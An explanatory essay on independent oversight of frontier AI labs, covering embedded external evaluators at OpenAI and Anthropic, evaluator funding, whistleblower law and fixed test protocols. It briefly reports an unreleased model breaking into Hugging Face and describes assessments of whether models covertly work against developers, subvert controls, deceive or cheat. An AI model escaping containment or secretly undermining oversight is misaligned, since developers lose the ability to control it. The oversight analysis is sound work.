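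A presidential commission found that some of NASA's safety staff worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. It recommended a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency. In 1993, following recommendations from that commission and the National Research Council, NASA set up a separate facility in West Virginia to verify and validate critical software. The facility now has about 270 employees and works under NASA's safety office.

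At first NASA's projects paid for the facility's reviews, so a manager who was short of money had a reason to buy fewer. NASA later removed that incentive by moving the cost to a central budget. That budget still can't cover every program on every mission, so the facility concentrates on software whose failure would do the most damage. Its staff report the faults they find but don't decide whether a mission flies.

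In 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, again killing seven people, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers refused. The investigators found that the engineers had in effect had to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe. The Shuttle programme also paid for much of the safety work meant to keep it in check.

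The investigators recommended a technical authority with the sole power to grant exceptions to technical requirements, which amounts to a veto over a narrow set of decisions. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA created such an authority but soon handed much of its work to engineering managers at its regional centres, who knew the hardware well but were also closer to the projects they oversaw.

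In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared the Shuttle Discovery "no go" because foam could still break off. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not fight the decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the Shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, though that does not prove Griffin was right. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin knew about the objections and took responsibility for overriding them.

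Separate oversight at NASA weakened because of budgets and convenience, even though the agency flew only a few Shuttle missions a year and had no rival about to launch a better Shuttle. An AI company that releases several models a year and faces close competitors can expect stronger pressure.

### The cost of distance, and the final word

A common objection to separate oversight is that the overseers would have less expertise. Few people know how to bring out a new model's abilities, and many of them would rather build models than inspect them. An oversight office far removed from development could end up with weaker staff who see only what developers send them.

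This is a good argument against physical distance and poor access, but a weaker one against separate pay and budgets, which don't have to take validators away from the models. Staff could also move between building and validation, as long as they don't review their own recent work. If four of a company's 20 best people switched sides each year and waited six months before reviewing anything they had helped to build, only about two would be under that restriction at any time, and they could still review everything else.

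Separate oversight also has limited effect if the chief executive makes the final decision. This is largely the case at OpenAI, while at Anthropic the chief executive shares the decision with an officer from the same leadership. Someone has to weigh safety against everything else, and a chief executive is at least clearly accountable for the result. A separate reporting line can't stop a determined chief executive, but it can make sure that the chief executive and the board know about any objection.

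A board may be less able to act on that knowledge than its formal powers suggest. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and within five days agreed to bring him back, after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave.

### Protection for staff who object

A validator who believes that the chief executive is wrong needs someone else to report to. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem.

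Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. So a validator whose manager softened a finding about ordinary privacy leaks would probably have to rely on other laws for protection. SB 53 also does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people to whom employees may report.

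That omission matters because validators increasingly work with outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed dismissing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

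Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI gave few details. It may have had a legitimate complaint, since a company can't let staff share whatever they like with an evaluator. But the researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from speaking freely, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A validator who doesn't know what got her colleagues fired may decide to tell an evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that risk by putting in writing what staff may share with outside evaluators, and by having someone outside research management investigate alleged breaches.

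## Evaluators from outside the company

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 relied on the company for their salaries. A developer can't dismiss or promote an evaluator who works for somebody else, but it usually decides what she may see, how long she has, whether it pays her and what she may publish. It can influence her findings through these decisions.

### What outsiders add

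A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how its members use outside assessors. They may ask an assessor to confirm an internal result, test the same claim by a different method, or supply skills and staff that the company lacks. Supplying skills and staff is useful but adds little independence, since a biologist who designs a test to a company's specifications is helping with its validation rather than checking it. To confirm internal results, the Forum suggests repeating tests whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. Assessors who only read the documents will miss errors that appear when someone runs the test.

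Two teams that search separately can also estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds six flaws in a monitoring system and another finds five, with three on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which puts the total at about ten. The teams have found eight between them, leaving about two undiscovered. If only one flaw were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 30. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams don't share notes. Teams with similar training tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

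Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an API, the remote connection that customers' software uses. This lets an evaluator learn how a model responds to her, but not whether the company's monitors cover all its agents or whether anybody reads the alarms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

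The proposed remedy is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as its employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. On-site evaluators can follow up an odd remark in a meeting or ask an engineer what a setting does. The company can also show them sensitive systems on its own computers instead of sending copies elsewhere.

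### What the developer still controls

How much access evaluators get depends partly on whether they must justify their requests or the company must justify its refusals. An evaluator who must justify each request has to guess what she will find before she has looked. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators start with the same access as employees who do similar work, and get anything else they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.

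Developers also control the schedule of outside evaluations. A six-week visit covers about 12% of a year, and the company knows the dates in advance. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least quarterly. If that isn't feasible yet, they would accept periodic visits of flexible length, plus an extra one after a serious incident.

How much the public learns from an outside evaluation depends on what the evaluator is allowed to publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the public report could include only the non-public information that the companies approved. An evaluator in this position may be unable to publish the evidence for an honest conclusion.

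*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole, because publishing it early would help attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that testers had too little time, which no attacker could use. If the delay were 90 days and the company released a model about every 110 days, the report would come out when the next model was nearly ready.

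The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. The Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. A shared minimum strengthens evaluators' bargaining position. If only one evaluator refuses to work without the right to publish, a developer can hire a less demanding one, but it can't if they all refuse. AEF-1 is voluntary, so this works only while the evaluators keep to it.

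### The first two embedded assessments

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic's staff had not noticed while building and using the system, which is good evidence that an outsider can add something even in a short time. The test provides little evidence of how safe the system was afterwards, because one person working alone can't tell how many flaws remain.

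METR carried out the next one in July and August with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than a few people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

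An investigator who can't query a model can read records of what it did but can't test an explanation. If the records suggest that a model broke out because it misread an instruction, the obvious test is to reword the instruction and run the model again. Without that test, several explanations may fit the records equally well. There may have been good security reasons for keeping such a model switched off, but doing so weakens the investigators' conclusions.

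### OpenAI's four assessors

After Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what OpenAI asked three of them to do, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the work of the fourth.

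| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Uses Goodfire's own software, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run, access and resources |
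| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, starting in early December |

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read selected internal tests and many past transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the individual evaluators, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Approval is a reasonable way to check for conflicts, but a company could also use it to keep out a known critic.

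If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises it with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that is not enough, it can approach the committee directly, so no executive can stop a complaint from reaching the board.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is a wait between working for an evaluator and working for a company it assesses. It makes the evaluator's staff less likely to soften a report in the hope of a job, and protects secrets if they later want to join a rival. Goodfire's case shows why disclosure matters. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more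 like contract work for OpenAI than an outside check, although refusing so much money suggests independence.

Transluce may publish results only on released models. This is a serious restriction, because the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on what unreleased models, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face, do inside the company. The board committee will receive the complete findings, including those on internal models.

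Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks, Apollo has to find the logs or get OpenAI to confirm the gap before publishing the claim. This rule guards against publishing office rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold a true statement. Apollo may still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

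### Objections to the access

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow remits and that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to staff. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

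OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. This answers the complaint that the programme is badly designed better than it answers the complaint that Altman promised something else, because a company doesn't need an industry standard to know what access its own employees have.

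The approved list matters more after the October dismissals, because an employee with a concern knows that her employer will find out if she contacts the assessors. OpenAI could keep control over documents and still allow private conversations, since it already has a rule against publishing unconfirmed remarks.

By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, objected that OpenAI had confined the work to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had set out to examine four claims, including that models had not tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. It can't settle that claim from a training record. Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

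Mowshowitz's mixed view seems fair. OpenAI took this on voluntarily, the partners are credible and the questions are worth asking, but the programme does not keep Altman's promise. Apollo had at least secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the terms. Without that right, a reader in 2027 might mistake a clean report on one part of one model's training for a clean report on OpenAI as a whole.

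### What Anthropic has done since its promise

On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to test models and safeguards (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). On 15 October, it reported that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

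A Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Syzov (2026) describes more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

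METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it described in October. The work may have begun under an earlier agreement.

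Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would interest every competitor. But readers have to take METR's word for how the evidence supports its conclusions. They can use the table of redactions to see how much they are taking on trust.

METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, which had published a report on the risks of automated research in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish its doubt about this borderline result without first persuading Anthropic's managers, which an employee would have had to do.

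Anthropic has therefore come closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI has, at least on paper, though its arrangement is less than two months old. Anthropic's safety roadmap also commits it to publishing a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them.

### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the evaluator. This needs no new law, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost of checking it. But it gives the evaluator a financial reason to report favourably. If a firm has a 90% chance of renewing a $10 million contract after a favourable report and a 50% chance after an unfavourable one, the unfavourable report costs it $4 million on average.

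Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. Accenture, one of the evaluators it chose, is large enough to survive losing almost any client, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it gains when they trust the models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate models. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

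An evaluator can also refuse payment, which removes the motive to please a client. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and workspace, so it still controls how many tests Transluce can run. Evaluators funded by donations may also have to please their donors.

A government can fund evaluators from taxes, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. The institute doesn't depend on developers for contracts, but it still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and it reportedly had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. A government may also want its own country's companies to do well.

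With a pooled fund, every developer would pay a levy, and an independent body would use the money to hire evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations* discusses separating payment from evaluation like this, so that the companies under review don't control the spending and taxpayers don't bear the cost. US national banks already pay fees that fund their supervisor, the OCC. Such a system fails if companies can choose whom they fund. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC for another fee-funded regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. A fund for AI evaluators would need to make payment compulsory and prevent developers from choosing their evaluators.

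### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where many industrial plants had to hire a private firm to audit their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

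The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and kept the other 240 on the old one as a control group. Under the new system, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated the readings at a random fifth of the sites the auditor had measured, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

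The researchers also sent technicians to plants in the control group to check the auditors' readings under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs, but the technicians found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the plant had not hired them. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audit scheme.

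Because the plants were chosen by lottery, the new system almost certainly caused the difference. But the experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or bonuses.

### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy, since it needs only a levy and someone to administer it. Random assignment is harder because it needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Many firms in Gujarat could measure smoke, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they need weeks to learn how a company works. Randomly reassigning them every year would waste much of that knowledge. Assigning them at random for two or three years, with no renewal, would preserve more of it and still give them no incentive to please the company in the hope of being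 rehired.

Back-checks would work well for some tests. A second team can repeat a hacking test on a saved snapshot of the exact model that the first team used, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. Back-checks would work badly for judgements about a model's hidden goals, because two honest evaluators may disagree and have no measurement that could settle the disagreement.

Back-checks alone would also need heavy penalties. If an honest report costs a firm $4 million in lost business, and back-checks cover one report in five, then to make dishonesty unprofitable, the firm must expect to lose at least $20 million if caught. Random assignment removes the $4 million loss, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

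Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it. The plants probably cleaned up because accurate readings now reached the regulator. Developers set most thresholds for AI models themselves, so an accurate report may have less effect. AI evaluators may also be more honest to begin with than the Gujarat auditors, who missed almost nine in ten violations, in which case changing who pays the evaluators would improve their reports less.

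### What the law requires

US states have begun to legislate on outside checks, but none of the laws surveyed in *Key Institutional Considerations* requires a developer to have an audit before 2028. The paper calls a body that assesses AI systems against set criteria an "independent verification organisation", shortened here to "verifier".

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
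| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | The state designates qualified verifiers, who need the designation by 2028; no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | The state may select up to five verifiers for a pilot |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | A state commission may study whether verifiers would be useful |
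| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Would require an assessment every six months by a federally licensed verifier |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would license verifiers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk |
| Ohio HB 628 | State bill, December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence for verifiers |

Illinois imposes the only firm duty in the table. According to the wording Charnock and colleagues quote, a developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the section of the act that requires it to publish a safety framework. An auditor could therefore find full compliance without testing a model, but might well discover that the company had skipped tests it promised. At one release every 110 days, a developer would release three or four models between December 2026 and the start of 2028.

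Under California's SB 813, a verifier must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods to earn a designation. The designation helps customers and insurers identify competent verifiers, but developers don't have to use a verifier.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER AI Act, developers would be required to have assessments, twice as often as in Illinois. For now, federal policy on outside checks rests mainly on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The European Union's code of practice is also a pledge, and it asks signatories to use qualified external evaluators.

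### Capture, scarce expertise and secrets

An evaluator who spends months inside a company may come to see things as its staff do. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. But in 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. *Key Institutional Considerations* raises the broader concern that evaluation on the companies' own terms will come to seem normal and will serve developers rather than the businesses and people who use AI.

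Charnock and colleagues respond by proposing terms fixed in advance, editorial control for the evaluator, and detailed public reports. These measures don't prevent deference, but they make it easier to spot because readers can compare what an evaluator asked for with what she got. Rotating evaluators would help more, though it would reduce some of the familiarity that makes embedding useful.

Expertise is scarce outside the companies too. METR has assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot in its methods would affect the checks on both companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract work they lack the skills to do, and want a body to accredit auditors and audit their work. They also warn against expanding auditing so fast that it becomes a box-ticking exercise. Funding such as Accenture's can pay to train more evaluators, but probably not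 many before the first Illinois audits.

Developers worry mainly about leaks. An evaluator who has worked inside two rival companies knows things that each would want to know about the other, and may pick up secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues propose vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, keeping them away from unrelated work and supervising them. Close supervision could undermine the assessment if a minder sits in on interviews. A company could instead record which files an evaluator opens and copies, without monitoring her conversations.

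Developers may also fear that an evaluator will find something embarrassing or illegal. Agreed procedures for publication and legal demands can reduce the risk of careless disclosure. These procedures should still let evaluators publish embarrassing findings, because a company has a reason to fix its failures if it knows outsiders may publish them.

An accurate finding can still have no effect on a company's decisions. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they carry little weight in real decisions. None of the evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic has an announced power to delay a release. Charnock and colleagues propose that each company name a senior employee who must answer the evaluators' recommendations, send serious unresolved concerns to the board, and publish a plan for acting on the recommendations it accepts.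 If the board did not act on a particularly serious concern, the evaluators would eventually be able to take it to a government body.

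## Fixed test protocols

An evaluator's finding can also have no effect if nobody agreed beforehand what it would mean. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed 52 of 100 hacking tasks. Managers could reply that the tasks were too easy, that only a score of 60 would have been worrying, or that the test should be run again. Any of these replies might be right, but the managers already know which ones would allow the model to be released.

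A fixed protocol is a written plan that settles such questions before anyone sees a result.

### The parts of a protocol

| Part | Example of a rule | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Named tests | Run hacking tests A, B and C on the release candidate | Dropping a test, or testing a different version, without telling anyone |
| Sample size | 3,000 runs of each test | Cutting the test to 300 runs to save computing power |
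| Elicitation effort | At least two engineers for ten days, with the best scaffold available | Stopping work once the score looks comfortably low |
| Threshold | 50 tasks out of 100 | Moving the bar after the score arrives |
| Stopping rule | One full test; a repeat only for a documented fault, with both results reported | Repeating a test until it gives the answer somebody wants |
| Guarded held-out test | Validators keep the questions and log every use | Tuning the model to the test |
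| Amendment procedure | Written, dated changes, approved by someone who does not decide on releases | Changing any of the other rules unnoticed |

A fixed protocol exposes the gaps that a shortage of time or computing power leaves in testing. A team with three days for a ten-day protocol won't finish, but its report will have to list what it skipped, and a manager who wants to release the model anyway will have to accept those omissions openly. The protocol also makes it easier for a validator to object when a manager asks for another run, because she can point to a rule that he approved months ago.

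Elicitation is the hardest part to fix in advance, because someone may invent a better scaffold halfway through the tests. So a rule should set a minimum effort and let testers do more.

According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic once had several rules of this kind, including a figure of 1% of computing power for elicitation, a sixfold safety buffer below each dangerous level of ability, and advance board approval of evaluations. Anthropic dropped these in October 2024, arguing that specific methods go out of date, that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also lengthened one of the intervals that triggered a full assessment from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests.

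These are good reasons, but compliance with the new wording is harder to check. Someone with access to the company's records could tell whether it had used 1% of its computing power for elicitation. It is much harder to tell whether testers have matched the effort of a likely attacker, the standard that replaced it in the 2024 version.

OpenAI has kept preset scores but gives them a smaller role. Its automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", which suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence and can order deeper tests before it makes a recommendation.

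### Five tries at one test

A developer who may repeat a test without limit can eventually get an unsafe model through it. If the model has a 10% chance of passing each independent try, its chance of passing at least once is 41% in five tries (1 − 0.9⁵), 65% in ten, and 88% in twenty.

Tries with the same model and the same questions tend to have similar results, so the true figure for five tries would be between 10% and 41%. Developers also change the model between tries, often for good reason, such as fixing a fault and needing to test the fix. But if the fix did nothing, the retest gives the unsafe model another chance to pass, and the team will probably take a pass as evidence that the fix worked.

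One remedy is to make each try harder to pass. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass at 10% across five tries, the test must let the unsafe model through only about 2% of the time on each. Another is to run all five tries whatever happens and count the passes. If the protocol requires four passes out of five, the unsafe model gets through about once in 2,000 attempts. A safe model that passes 95% of single tries would get through 98% of the time. (Requiring five out of five would fail that safe model almost a quarter of the time, which would give managers a fair reason to complain about the protocol.)

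The same calculation applies to a company that tests five model snapshots and releases whichever one passed, or hires five evaluators and publishes the most favorable report.

### How repeated use leaks a held-out test

Each try also reveals something about the test, even if the developer never sees the questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a candidate who knows none of the answers hands in 100 sheets of random guesses. The examiner tells her only the total score for each sheet. She reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then fills in a final sheet with the majority answer to each question. That sheet will score about 60%, but she would still score about 50% on a new test. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack in 2015.

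A team that tries 100 changes to its training method and keeps those that raise the held-out score is unintentionally doing something similar.

Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The team sends each query to a program instead of looking at the held-out results. The program compares the model's score on the team's own data with its score on the held-out test. If the two are close, it returns only the first score, which the team already knew. If they differ by more than a set margin, the model has probably fitted quirks of the team's data, and the program returns the held-out score with random noise added. It also varies the margin slightly at random, to make the exact held-out score hard to work out. Each noisy score uses up part of a fixed allowance, and the team needs a new test when the allowance runs out.

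Dwork and colleagues tried this on simulated data with random labels, so no method could really do better than 50%. When they reused an ordinary held-out set to choose which variables to keep, the resulting classifier appeared to be more than 60% accurate. With the new method, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

The method suits large tests better than small ones. On a test of 1,000 questions, a point or two of noise does little harm. A test of dangerous hacking might have only 20 tasks, each worth five points, so enough noise to hide one task's result could also hide a real change in ability. For a test that small, validators would do better to tell the training team only whether the model passed, and to retire the tasks after one or two releases.

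### Choosing the best variant, and registering trials

AI leaderboards show what developers do when they are free to retry a test. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some companies could privately test many variants of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

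Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which received scores of 1,052 and 1,069. A developer could have gained 17 points by entering the same model twice and reporting the higher score. This was a single pair, and Meta's 27 variants were not identical, so the highest score among them may partly reflect a better model. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer was welcome to submit several variants. Visitors' votes also measure popularity rather than safety, but a company that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could likewise test several variants and report the lowest score.

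A protocol should name the version under test. An experimental variant of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, reached second place on the leaderboard, while the version Meta released ranked around thirtieth.

Medicine has more experience of fixing a plan in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. From 2000, researchers registered their trials publicly and named the main outcome in advance. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

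In 12 of those 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on another measure of heart health. Without registration, they might have presented that measure as the main one, which would have given a success rate of about half, close to the earlier figure.

The comparison can't establish that registration caused the fall, because nobody assigned trials to the two periods at random. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over the same decades, which makes it harder for a new drug to add any benefit, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the later trials used placebos less often or had different ties to industry, and neither explained the change. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall, but nobody knows how much.

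An AI company testing for dangerous abilities hopes to find nothing, whereas a heart researcher hopes to find an effect. Fixing the test plan in advance should therefore produce more alarming results in AI.

### The thresholds that Claude Opus 4.6 reached

To decide whether it could rule out its entry-level researcher threshold, Anthropic set cutoff scores in advance on a series of AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 reached most of those scores.

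| Task | Preset threshold | Opus 4.6 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making low-level computer code faster | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with an experimental scaffold) | Yes |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times | Yes |
| Raising a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | Yes |
| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | About 21 | Yes |
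| A second set of research tasks (weighted average) | 0.6 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | No |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 66% | No |

Anthropic then relied on the survey of 16 staff, which asked whether the model, with three months of improvements to its tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Several of the five who said yes gave other answers that seemed to contradict this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as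 0 out of 16.

There is a good case that the decision was sound. Under the preset scores, a low result ruled the danger out and a high one called for closer scrutiny, which Anthropic carried out. The test's tasks were short and self-contained, whereas a researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks, and staff reported that the model was weak at this. According to company records, the model also failed many real tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

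The decision also changed little in practice. Crossing the threshold would have required AI Safety Level 3 security, which Anthropic already had. It would also have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from a model with bad goals, which the company prepared anyway in its sabotage report. Anthropic published the awkward figures too, and called its case for ruling out the danger "more tenuous than for any previous model".

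The argument that the rule failed to hold rests on the survey that replaced it. The survey had no preset number of yes answers that would trigger action. Anthropic describes following up only with the five people who said yes. That could lower the count but not raise it, although some of the other eleven may also have misunderstood the question. Previous surveys had concentrated on the models' heaviest users, while this one deliberately included other staff because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. But Anthropic also noted that people need experience with a model to judge it well, and changing the sample makes the result hard to compare with earlier ones.

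Anthropic's conclusion was probably right. It would have expected a model at the threshold to get many yes answers from staff across most kinds of work, and even the original five out of 16 fell short of that. But Anthropic had no fixed second step for when its first tests stopped being informative. In January, for instance, it could have decided to survey 40 people with a fixed question, follow up with everyone or no one, and treat ten yes answers as reaching the threshold.

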